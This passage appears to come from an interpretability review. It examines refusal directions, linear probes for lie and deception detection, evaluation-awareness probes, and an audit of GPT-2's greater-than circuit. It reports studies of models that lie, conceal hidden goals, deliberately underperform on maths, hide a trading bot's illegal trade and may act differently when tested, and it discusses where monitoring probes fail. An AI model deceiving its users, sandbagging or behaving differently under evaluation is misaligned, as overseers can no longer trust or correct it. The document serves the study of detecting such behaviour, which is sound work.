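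The refusals discussed so far were all responses to harm, or to something the model treated as harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some types concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concern requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for most pairs of types had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety types were more similar to each other than to the rest.

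A cosine of 0.5 could arise without any overlap between two types of refusal. For ten of the 11 types, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two types of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, so neither type is closer to the other than to the harmless prompts. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the other two are 60° apart, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. The directions are clearly different, but their similarity is poor evidence of a common mechanism.

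Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by giving each type of refusal its own controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise impossible to know, and another makes a comparable unsafe request. The other two are controls, which change these prompts as little as possible to make them answerable. They kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls.

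At the layer where they were most alike, the directions for the two types had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. This is much better evidence that the types share something, although choosing that layer raises the figures somewhat. Son and colleagues add that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the average of the two directions, but those figures follow from the cosines, so they aren't further evidence, and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

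They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish refused prompts from their controls. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Probes trained on one type didn't transfer equally well to the other.

| Trained on | Tested on safety refusals | Tested on knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusals | 0.58–0.63 | 0.95–0.96 |

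The safety probes worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, so they probably detect something the two types share. The knowledge probes did worse on safety refusals, and the reason is less clear. Son and colleagues think refusals for lack of knowledge depend less on the shared signal. But many of the knowledge prompts contain made-up names, so a probe could score well by recognising those names and then fail on safety prompts, which name real targets. Using made-up names in all four kinds of prompt would show which explanation is right.

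Matched prompts don't guarantee similar directions, though. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm in Qwen3-4B, using 64 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair share a template. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, while adding "2006" makes it clear. The cosines between the most effective directions were only 0.09 to 0.19. The cosine between missing knowledge and harm was 0.19, far below what Son and colleagues found for much the same comparison.

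Prompt selection may explain part of the difference. Son and colleagues kept only cases where the models refused, so both of their directions include the difference between refusing and answering. Itai and colleagues kept prompts that should lead the model to abstain, whether or not it did. The model always refused the harmful prompts but answered some of the ambiguous and unanswerable ones. Including those answered prompts brings the averages closer together, so the directions contain less of the refusal itself. Itai and colleagues also drew each type of prompt from a different dataset, while Son and colleagues used the same topics for both types.

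Itai and colleagues then recomputed the directions using the 2024 approach, from sets of prompts that came from unrelated sources. These directions had consistently weaker effects, which supports the concern that the earlier contrast included irrelevant differences. However, the comparison favored the directions computed from template pairs, because all the test prompts were template pairs too.

### Why similar steering effects can't settle the question

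Joad and colleagues also steered the three models with all 11 directions. As they increased the steering strength, the models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the pattern was much the same for nearly every direction. They describe this as a single control knob, which might suggest a single mechanism.

But different mechanisms could produce the same result. Suppose a later part of the model triggers a refusal when activations move far enough along some direction *w*. If *r* and *w* both have length 1, steering with *r* at strength α moves the activation towards a refusal by

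$$\alpha\,(r \cdot w)$$

where $r \cdot w$ is the cosine between them. Now take two perpendicular directions that are each at 45° to *w*. They have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with *w*, so steering with either one has exactly the same effect on refusal. One of them could represent harm and the other missing knowledge. Steering shows only that both have some influence on whatever triggers the refusal.

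The steering strength also affects how similar the directions look. Joad and colleagues looked for a strength that brought refusals of harmful prompts to at least 90%, which makes the effects more alike. In 30 of the 33 reported combinations of direction and model, the steered model refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts and at least 90% of the harmless ones. Directions that make a model refuse almost everything can't look very different from one another. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left refusals at about 50%, the same as without steering.

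The refusals did differ in wording. Directions for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and directions for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. A score that records only whether the model refused doesn't measure this difference.

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoder features. Some features were active across many types of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject. This is better evidence of a shared part than the steering results, but they examined only the token position just before the reply. As they point out, activations there reflect the model's commitment to a response more than its processing of the request. They might have found much less in common if they had looked earlier in the prompt.

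### One mechanism, separate mechanisms or a shared output

At least three structures would fit the steering results, and they differ in what happens when an experiment disrupts one part:

| Structure | Steering with either type's direction | Disrupting the recognition of harm | Disrupting the step that produces the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | More refusals | Affects every type | Affects every type |
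| Different inputs to a shared output stage | More refusals | Affects only safety refusals | Affects every type |
| Separate mechanisms | More refusals | Affects only safety refusals | Affects only one type |

Joad and colleagues have some evidence against a single mechanism for refusal. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. But the size of the effect is unclear because, according to the paper's text, refusals on safety prompts collapsed, while the same removal eliminated only 2–14% of refusals on a pooled set of prompts.

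Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found something closer to a double dissociation in Gemma-2-9B. They compared requests for harmful content with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two types of prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Without intervention, the model refused every prompt. Ablating the features most associated with harmful content lowered refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the features for questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features changed neither rate.

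The 35% partly reflects how they measured refusal. When a second model judged the replies, it classed 65% of the original answers to questions about the model as formal refusals and 35% as deflections. After the ablation, 40% were formal refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. The ablation therefore changed how the model worded its refusals more than whether it refused, and the model disclosed hardly more than before. The samples were also small, with 10 to 20 test prompts per type.

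Khindkar and Povarova tested the wording directly by adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the model. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but terms associated with harmful content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The list of terms included "I cannot provide", which could appear in any refusal, so the increase may partly reflect more formal refusals rather than more talk of harm.

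In the opposite experiment, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens in refusals of harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova call this effect much weaker and conclude that the two directions have different roles. The effect is weaker in absolute terms, but it is a thirteenfold increase, compared with fourfold in the first experiment. Whether the directions differ in this respect therefore depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases.

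They also asked whether the two types have separate circuits or feed into a shared one. They favour separate circuits because ablations of the two sets of features had their effects at different layers. That would also happen if two recognition processes at different depths led to the same output stage, and one of their results fits this explanation better. Ablating the harmful-content features at layer 20 had almost no effect on responses to questions about the model, but at layer 31, near the end, it changed compliance by similar amounts for both types (0.75 and 0.65 on a five-point scale). The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.35.

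The evidence best supports the view that different types of refusal have different inputs but share an output stage. Harmfulness is detectable before the refusal signal, some interventions affect only one type, and different types become similar just before the reply. The shared stage may be quite superficial. In one of Son and colleagues' models, the direction common to both types promoted words like "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed words like "yes" and "sure".

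Son and colleagues propose a different order, in which a model first commits to refusing and specifies the reason only in its last layers. But they examined only the last token of the prompt, so they would have missed any recognition of the reason at earlier tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of harmfulness. The two accounts are compatible if the late layers determine how the model expresses a reason it has already identified.

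A researcher would need to vary the decision to refuse and the wording separately to find out whether the shared stage represents a decision or only a way of speaking. The prompt "Write a note apologising for missing dinner" should produce "I'm sorry" without a refusal, and an instruction to decline requests in rhyme should produce refusals without the stock phrases. A signal for declining should appear only in the second case. The apology would also serve as a negative control for scoring methods that count phrases. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) report in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that the answer format can also change whether a refusal appears. A claim based on one format therefore needs testing in others.

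Tests can also vary the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly reports that subcategories of harm are related but don't share one direction. It also warns that directions can score well by detecting superficial features of the prompts, and that tests on prompts similar to the original ones often miss this. Claims that a model recognises harm may therefore need the same scrutiny as claims that it refuses.

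## Applying the tests to claims about deception and test awareness

Researchers also look for signs of deception inside models, so that a monitor could catch a lie without knowing the right answer. Most of this work uses probes, the simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training picks the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 for examples labelled as lies and near 0 for honest ones. If $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, then $w \cdot h + b = 3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, so $p$, the probability of a lie, is about 0.82.

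*Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the popularity of probes to studies from about 2015 to 2018, which tested whether properties such as a sentence's length could be recovered from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains some information, but not that the model uses it or that the label on the training data is the right name for it.

### Falsehood, lying and deception

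Many probes are trained on templated statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" (true) and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" (false). Any other feature that separates the true statements from the false ones fits the labels equally well. The probe might detect that "Krasnodar" and "Russia" often occur together, or that the model assigns one sentence a higher probability. Adding "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia" helps, because this sentence is false even though the two names often occur together. But a probe trained only on statements about cities could still depend on something specific to that topic.

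Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) that lie detectors face conceptual as well as empirical obstacles. One obstacle is that truth, lying and deception are different. A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Deception also requires an aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), describe deception as trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

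| Case | False statement? | Contrary belief? | Aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats an outdated fact | Yes | No | No |
| The model has learned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| The model writes a villain's lines in a story | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model denies a mistake so that its user won't correct it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model gives a true but selective answer to hide the mistake | No | No | Yes |

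A perfect detector of false statements would flag the first four cases and miss the last.

### From instructed lies to other lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) went beyond true and false statements. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026), one of the 2025 paper's probes was trained on true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the training data contained no lies. The statements were the same under both instructions, and the probe didn't use their last five tokens. The two conditions differed in the role that the instruction gave the model.

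The probes were tested on behaviour that no one had directly instructed. In one scenario, a model playing a trading bot makes an illegal trade and then has to explain it to its manager. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the original headline result as catching at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. When they repeated the work, they got 73.2%. The released code had set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. Even the lower figure shows that the probes detected something that transfers from bare instructions to a quite different situation.

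Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them. A model may deny knowing something when the user has stated a harmful purpose, pick a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or claim the opposite of its established description of itself. Cooney and colleagues report that accuracy in the benchmark's tests was near chance in many settings, both for this kind of probe and for a method that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions.

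Different types of deception may be only partly alike inside a model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe trained on a type was among the three best at detecting it. Chance would give about three such cases if 16 probes were competing. But many probes did well on types such as evasion and forgery, so part of the signal seems to be shared.

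### What the probes respond to

Von Klinski and colleagues compared probes on answers that three models gave in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, true answers came from an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones from a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then put both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

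They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- For likelihood, a long series of rounds rewards wrong answers until the model expects another one.
- For persona belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

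The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
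| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on instructions did well only when the prompts differed. The probes trained on true and false statements passed the likelihood test, so likelihood isn't their main problem in this model. Compliance is a more serious problem, since nearly every earlier probe ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. One could object that "(13)" is also a bad answer because it ignores the instructions, so these probes may detect bad answers in general instead of obedience.

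The new probe is also linear, and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on true and false statements in chat format, along with questions that included an instruction to answer incorrectly. They filled in both the right and the wrong answer to these questions, so the true answer disobeyed the instruction and the false answer followed it. As they point out, the probe's perfect scores on the compliance test are therefore unsurprising. The result on personas is more informative, because the training data contained no personas.

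There are probably other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. The new probe also doesn't measure intent to mislead, because Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, even if the persona would mean it sincerely. This definition is sensible for protecting users from false information, but "detects statements the default assistant would reject" describes the result better than "detects deception".

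### When the label may be wrong

A probe can score low because it is poor or because the examples are mislabeled. Smith and colleagues give three reasons why researchers often can't tell honest examples from deceptive ones.

Deceptive behaviour may be only a learned response. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give Alice wrong answers needn't be trying to make her believe anything.

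The model may also be role-playing. In one test prompt, a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. This would count as dishonest under the test's rules, although writing a character who lies is different from lying to the reader.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the secret-agent prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Calling Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie assumes that it still believed it was Gemini.

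In their analysis, knowing any two of an agent's belief, desire and action helps to predict the third. If a hungry animal walks past food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the belief and the desire. In a conversation, the model's only action is usually another statement, which could itself be a lie.

An early version of one Liars' Bench setting shows how this affects labels. The user says that a correct answer will help to build a weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model answered incorrectly on purpose but didn't hide that it was doing so. The prompts have since been revised, and other models may have reacted differently.

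### Checking what the model believes

One reply is to verify separately that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. They kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the beliefs on new tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, which requires choosing a masculine or feminine ending. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the intended gender in 78% of such cases.

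They compared lies from these models with lies that the unmodified models told when prompted to. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
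| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes still ranked the trained lies above honest answers more often than not, but the cut-offs that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain this, because the probe trained on instructions was still near chance when a prompt produced the same gender secret without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that case. A second model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

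Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside the aim to mislead and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
- The model states it once the researchers remove whatever pressure it was under.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

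One study trained probes on 163,016 conversations, nearly all of them artificial. In half of these, the assistant contradicts something established earlier, and in the other half it is honest. The study then tested the probes on cases where the text alone can't reveal the lie. In one test, two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

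This is a much better control than comparing different sentences, because wording and topic can't explain the result. Fine-tuning might still explain it, since a model trained on a topic may process questions about it differently even when it answers honestly. A useful additional control would be a model with the same amount of training on the topic but no information to conceal.

Across eight such models, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model doesn't believe it has the goal when it denies having it, and they report as support that its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues had found that such models reason about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Both can be right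 if the belief is active during maths but not when someone asks about it. But explaining a probe's failure by a missing belief is risky, because the same argument could excuse any failure.

The probes also had little advantage over asking the model whether it had been truthful. Comparing how strongly the model favoured "Yes" or "No" in answer gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

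The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Nobody trained them to do this for an experiment. The probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues left out answers that their judge rated as partly false, which makes the task easier. The false answers may also share an official style that the probes could be detecting.

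### Probes for test awareness

A model that can tell it's being tested may behave better than it would in use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness or test awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained six kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe used prompts that ask whether the model is being tested, followed by a letter standing for "yes" or "no". They subtracted the activations at one answer from those at the other, and alternated which letter stood for "yes".

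On a separate set of test-like and deployment-like prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and a count of special characters gave 0.598, so neither feature alone explains the probe's score. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high. The probe also misclassified real users' requests as tests when the requests looked like benchmark maths problems.

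The probe classified all the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 81% of a set of role-play prompts. If the model itself recognises these scenarios as artificial, deception studies that use them may be measuring how it behaves in a test. But adding the probe's direction to the model's activations hardly changed its behaviour. When a prompt told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, this steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

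### Holding the format fixed

Most test prompts look like benchmarks, with numbered options or a fixed layout, and most real requests don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a factorial design in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training with format varied |
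|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A probe trained in the usual way, only on benchmark questions and real requests, classified almost entirely by format. Making real requests more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect on its classifications, so layout matters more than tone. This result doesn't apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' preferred probe, which was trained on answers to a question.

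After training on all four groups, a probe could apparently recognise a test in either format. This could reflect a signal for test awareness that survives the control, or features specific to each group. The conversational test prompts are opening lines from a single dialogue dataset and are shorter than the rest, and another model rewrote the real requests. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so they can't rule out the second explanation. Testing the probe on conversational evaluations from a new source would help to distinguish the two.

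In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the models themselves to classify prompts. The best of 37 models reached an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. On Devbunova's four groups, the best reached only 0.622, and some models that had done well on the ordinary transcripts fell to chance.

Probes seemed more robust. When Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from another dataset, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The signal therefore survives rewording, but it could still depend on format, because the rewording didn't put test prompts and real requests into the same format.

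They also steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, which changed its behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not. Steering towards "test" made the model comply with more harmful requests. Yet across 35 models, telling models that a grader would assess their responses made them comply with fewer. If the direction represented a belief about being tested, we would expect both interventions to have similar effects. This counts against the label, though the comparison is rough because the second result is an average over many models.

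Different measures of test awareness also did not correlate well across models. Of the 15 correlations between six measures, only one was significant, between detecting tests and resisting misleading framing. There was almost no correlation between how well a model classified transcripts and how well a probe worked on it (−0.11). This is poor convergent validity, though many models scored near chance, and unreliable scores can't correlate strongly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a later study of six models, still uses the old comparison between real user conversations and evaluation datasets.

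### Evidence for a claim about behaviour in use

To move from a template to behaviour in use, a claim about either construct needs several kinds of evidence, and only some of it exists:

| Evidence | Deception | Test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing with the known confounds varied | Available for likelihood, persona and obedience | One design, whose two kinds of test prompt come from different sources |
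| Independent evidence of the model's belief | Available for some prompted and fine-tuned lies | Largely missing |
| Success on behaviour that nobody created for the study | Political falsehoods in existing models | Missing for probes with format controlled |
| Interventions that change the behaviour as the label predicts | Weak | Mixed |
| Evidence of an aim to mislead | Missing | Not needed |

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it through interventions. A direction that identifies lies may therefore play no part in producing them.

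Experiments that vary what the listener knows could help supply the missing evidence about aims. Suppose a model has deleted a file by mistake and its user asks what happened. In one version, the user has no other source of information. In the other, the user has already seen the log, and the model knows this. A model that lies to mislead the user has much less reason to lie in the second version, while one that denies mistakes by reflex should deny this one in both. Researchers could then test whether a probe distinguishes strategic denials from reflexive ones with the same wording. For test awareness, they could similarly give a model identical tasks with and without credible evidence that its answers will have real consequences, and check whether the probe's score predicts how its behaviour changes.

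## Judging a published claim and wording one's own

The evidence for a broad claim is often incomplete, as it is for deception and test awareness, but a researcher can still report a useful result by making a narrower claim. A reader can judge a published paper by finding the broadest claim in its title, abstract or conclusion, deciding what level of claim it is, and looking for the tests required at that level and every narrower one.

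The example in the table is a circuit in GPT-2 small that favours later years in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The last column of each row shows what a researcher could write if the circuit passed all the tests up to that row.

| Level | Tests needed, besides those in the rows above | Sentence that passing would license |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Faithfulness on prompts not used in the search, with the spread across prompts; a second kind of ablation; random circuits of the same size | "On these prompts, the circuit recovers 89% of the model's preference for later years." |
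| Template family | New words in every slot; repeated searches on new samples; ablation of the circuit alone | "The model relies on these components to favour later years in sentences of this form." |
| Task | Transfer to and from other wordings; correct predictions of the model's errors | "The model relies on these components to complete ranges of numbers in the wordings we tested." |
| Capability | Several dissimilar tasks that need the capability, matched controls that don't, and a double dissociation | "These components help the model compare the sizes of numbers." |
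| Behaviour in use | Ablation on ordinary text, with a check for damage to other behaviour | "The model relies on these components when it writes about dates and amounts." |

### An audit of the greater-than circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) described the circuit in the table and concluded that GPT-2 small uses "a complex mechanism that activates across diverse contexts". This is at least a claim about a task, and the subtitle, which refers to mathematical abilities, suggests a claim about a capability.

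Hanna and colleagues built every prompt in their main experiment from one template, which they filled with 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and with start years from the 12th to the 18th century. They searched for the circuit on 490 prompts and tested it on 10,000, but both sets took their nouns from the same list.

The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to "01", so 1732 becomes 1701. The search can therefore find components that read the start year, carry it forward or use it. It can't find those that detect a range of years, because the original and corrupted prompts both contain one. In at least one of the circuit's heads, attention to the start year is also unusually low when the year ends in "01", so the corruption may change the amount of attention to the year as well as the year itself.

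The metric is the total probability of later years minus the total probability of all other two-digit endings. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 percentage points. The circuit has seven attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the probability of later years. With everything else corrupted, the circuit scored 72.7 points, about 89% of the full model's score. Hanna and colleagues don't give the circuit's spread across prompts. On a second metric, which measures how sharply probability rises at the start year, the circuit scored 8 points and the model 6, so the circuit exaggerates this part of the behaviour by a third.

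Corrupting only the circuit lowered the score to −36.6 points. GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to the 15 or 20 years after the start year. If the corrupted circuit passes on "01", the model should favour endings from about 02 to 20, which are too early for most prompts and would make the score negative. General damage would probably have left the score closer to zero, so this result supports the claim that the circuit carries the start year.

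Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts:

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small favours | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Later years (correct) | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| The price range of a luxury item, starting at 1732 dollars | Higher prices (correct) | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Larger numbers (correct) | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP block and two more heads |
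| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 again (wrong) | The model uses other components |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Later years (wrong) | Recovers over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers (wrong) | Recovers over 90% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to one sentence. But the last three make "greater-than" a doubtful name for it. The circuit makes larger numbers more likely in sentences that require smaller ones, and the model doesn't use it for a sentence that explicitly requires a larger number. None of the prompts requires the model to pick the larger of two given numbers. "Continues a range upwards" would describe the results better.

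Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) discuss these failures openly. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability, and note that the MLP blocks might simply have memorised which years come after each start year. Their conference poster describes the other contexts more cautiously than the abstract does: "In some contexts, it does, using the same circuit; in others, it does not."

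Hanna and colleagues measured transfer in only one direction, because they didn't look for circuits on the other prompts and test them on the original template. They also didn't test whether ablating the circuit damages unrelated tasks. It probably would, because the circuit contains a third of the model's MLP blocks.

### Later tests of the same circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits:

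- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead on 40–60% of prompts.
- Independence requires that, once the circuit is corrupted, the scores of what remains have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality requires every edge to matter more than edges from random paths that the researchers add to the circuit.

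| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating what followed a word earlier), in a two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Argument names in Python documentation, in a four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

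The entry is "unclear" because the paper contradicts itself. The main text counts that circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter more than random ones.

The greater-than circuit failed the equivalence test, outperforming the model on only 7% of prompts. This is less serious than it sounds, because the test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was always very slightly worse would also fail. The minimality result is more useful, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the circuit's edges without reducing its faithfulness. However, they tested a simplified version from the ACDC paper, so the result doesn't directly show how many edges the original circuit could lose.

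The circuit also passed some easier tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the model's edges. Corrupting it did more damage than corrupting random circuits of the same size. It is therefore far from an arbitrary part of the model, even though it failed all three strict tests.

Another later study, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, approximates GPT-2 small's MLP blocks with a separate network whose features people can often interpret. Several features pushed the model toward large numbers, but some favored the same numbers whatever the start year, and one was active only for start years ending in 06 to 14. In the earlier account, the combined output of the MLP blocks shifts with the start year.

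The two accounts may still be compatible. Goodfire, an interpretability company, selected the features using a single prompt about a war that began in 1711, then picked out the clearest examples by hand. This selection only requires features to work for start years near 11. Hanna and colleagues had also found that no single neuron separates earlier from later years, but the summed contributions of many neurons do. Many narrow features could combine in the same way.

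All this evidence supports a claim about the template family and part of one about the task:

In GPT-2 small, seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks carry the start year through sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and raise the probability of later years. They recover about 89% of the model's preference for later years on this template and most of it on two related templates. They also raise the probability of larger numbers when a smaller one would be correct.

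Repeating the search on new samples would make the first sentence better supported. Supporting a claim that GPT-2 small compares numbers would require tasks in which it has to compare them.

### Audits of published work

One reason to check papers this closely is that their authors seldom state what their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu, who found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of their ten papers, coded each paper on four questions:

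| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what would justify it? | 8 implied a causal claim; 2 made one explicitly without a justification |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 6 discussed some; 4 stated none |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption is false? | 3 partly; 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a score such as faithfulness as enough to support a causal claim? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

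The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. This is a useful warning, but some of the codes are debatable. The original IOI paper received a "no" on the third question, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently, and reported large differences. Their search comes close to testing an assumption on Lin and Liu's own list, that the circuit includes every relevant pathway.

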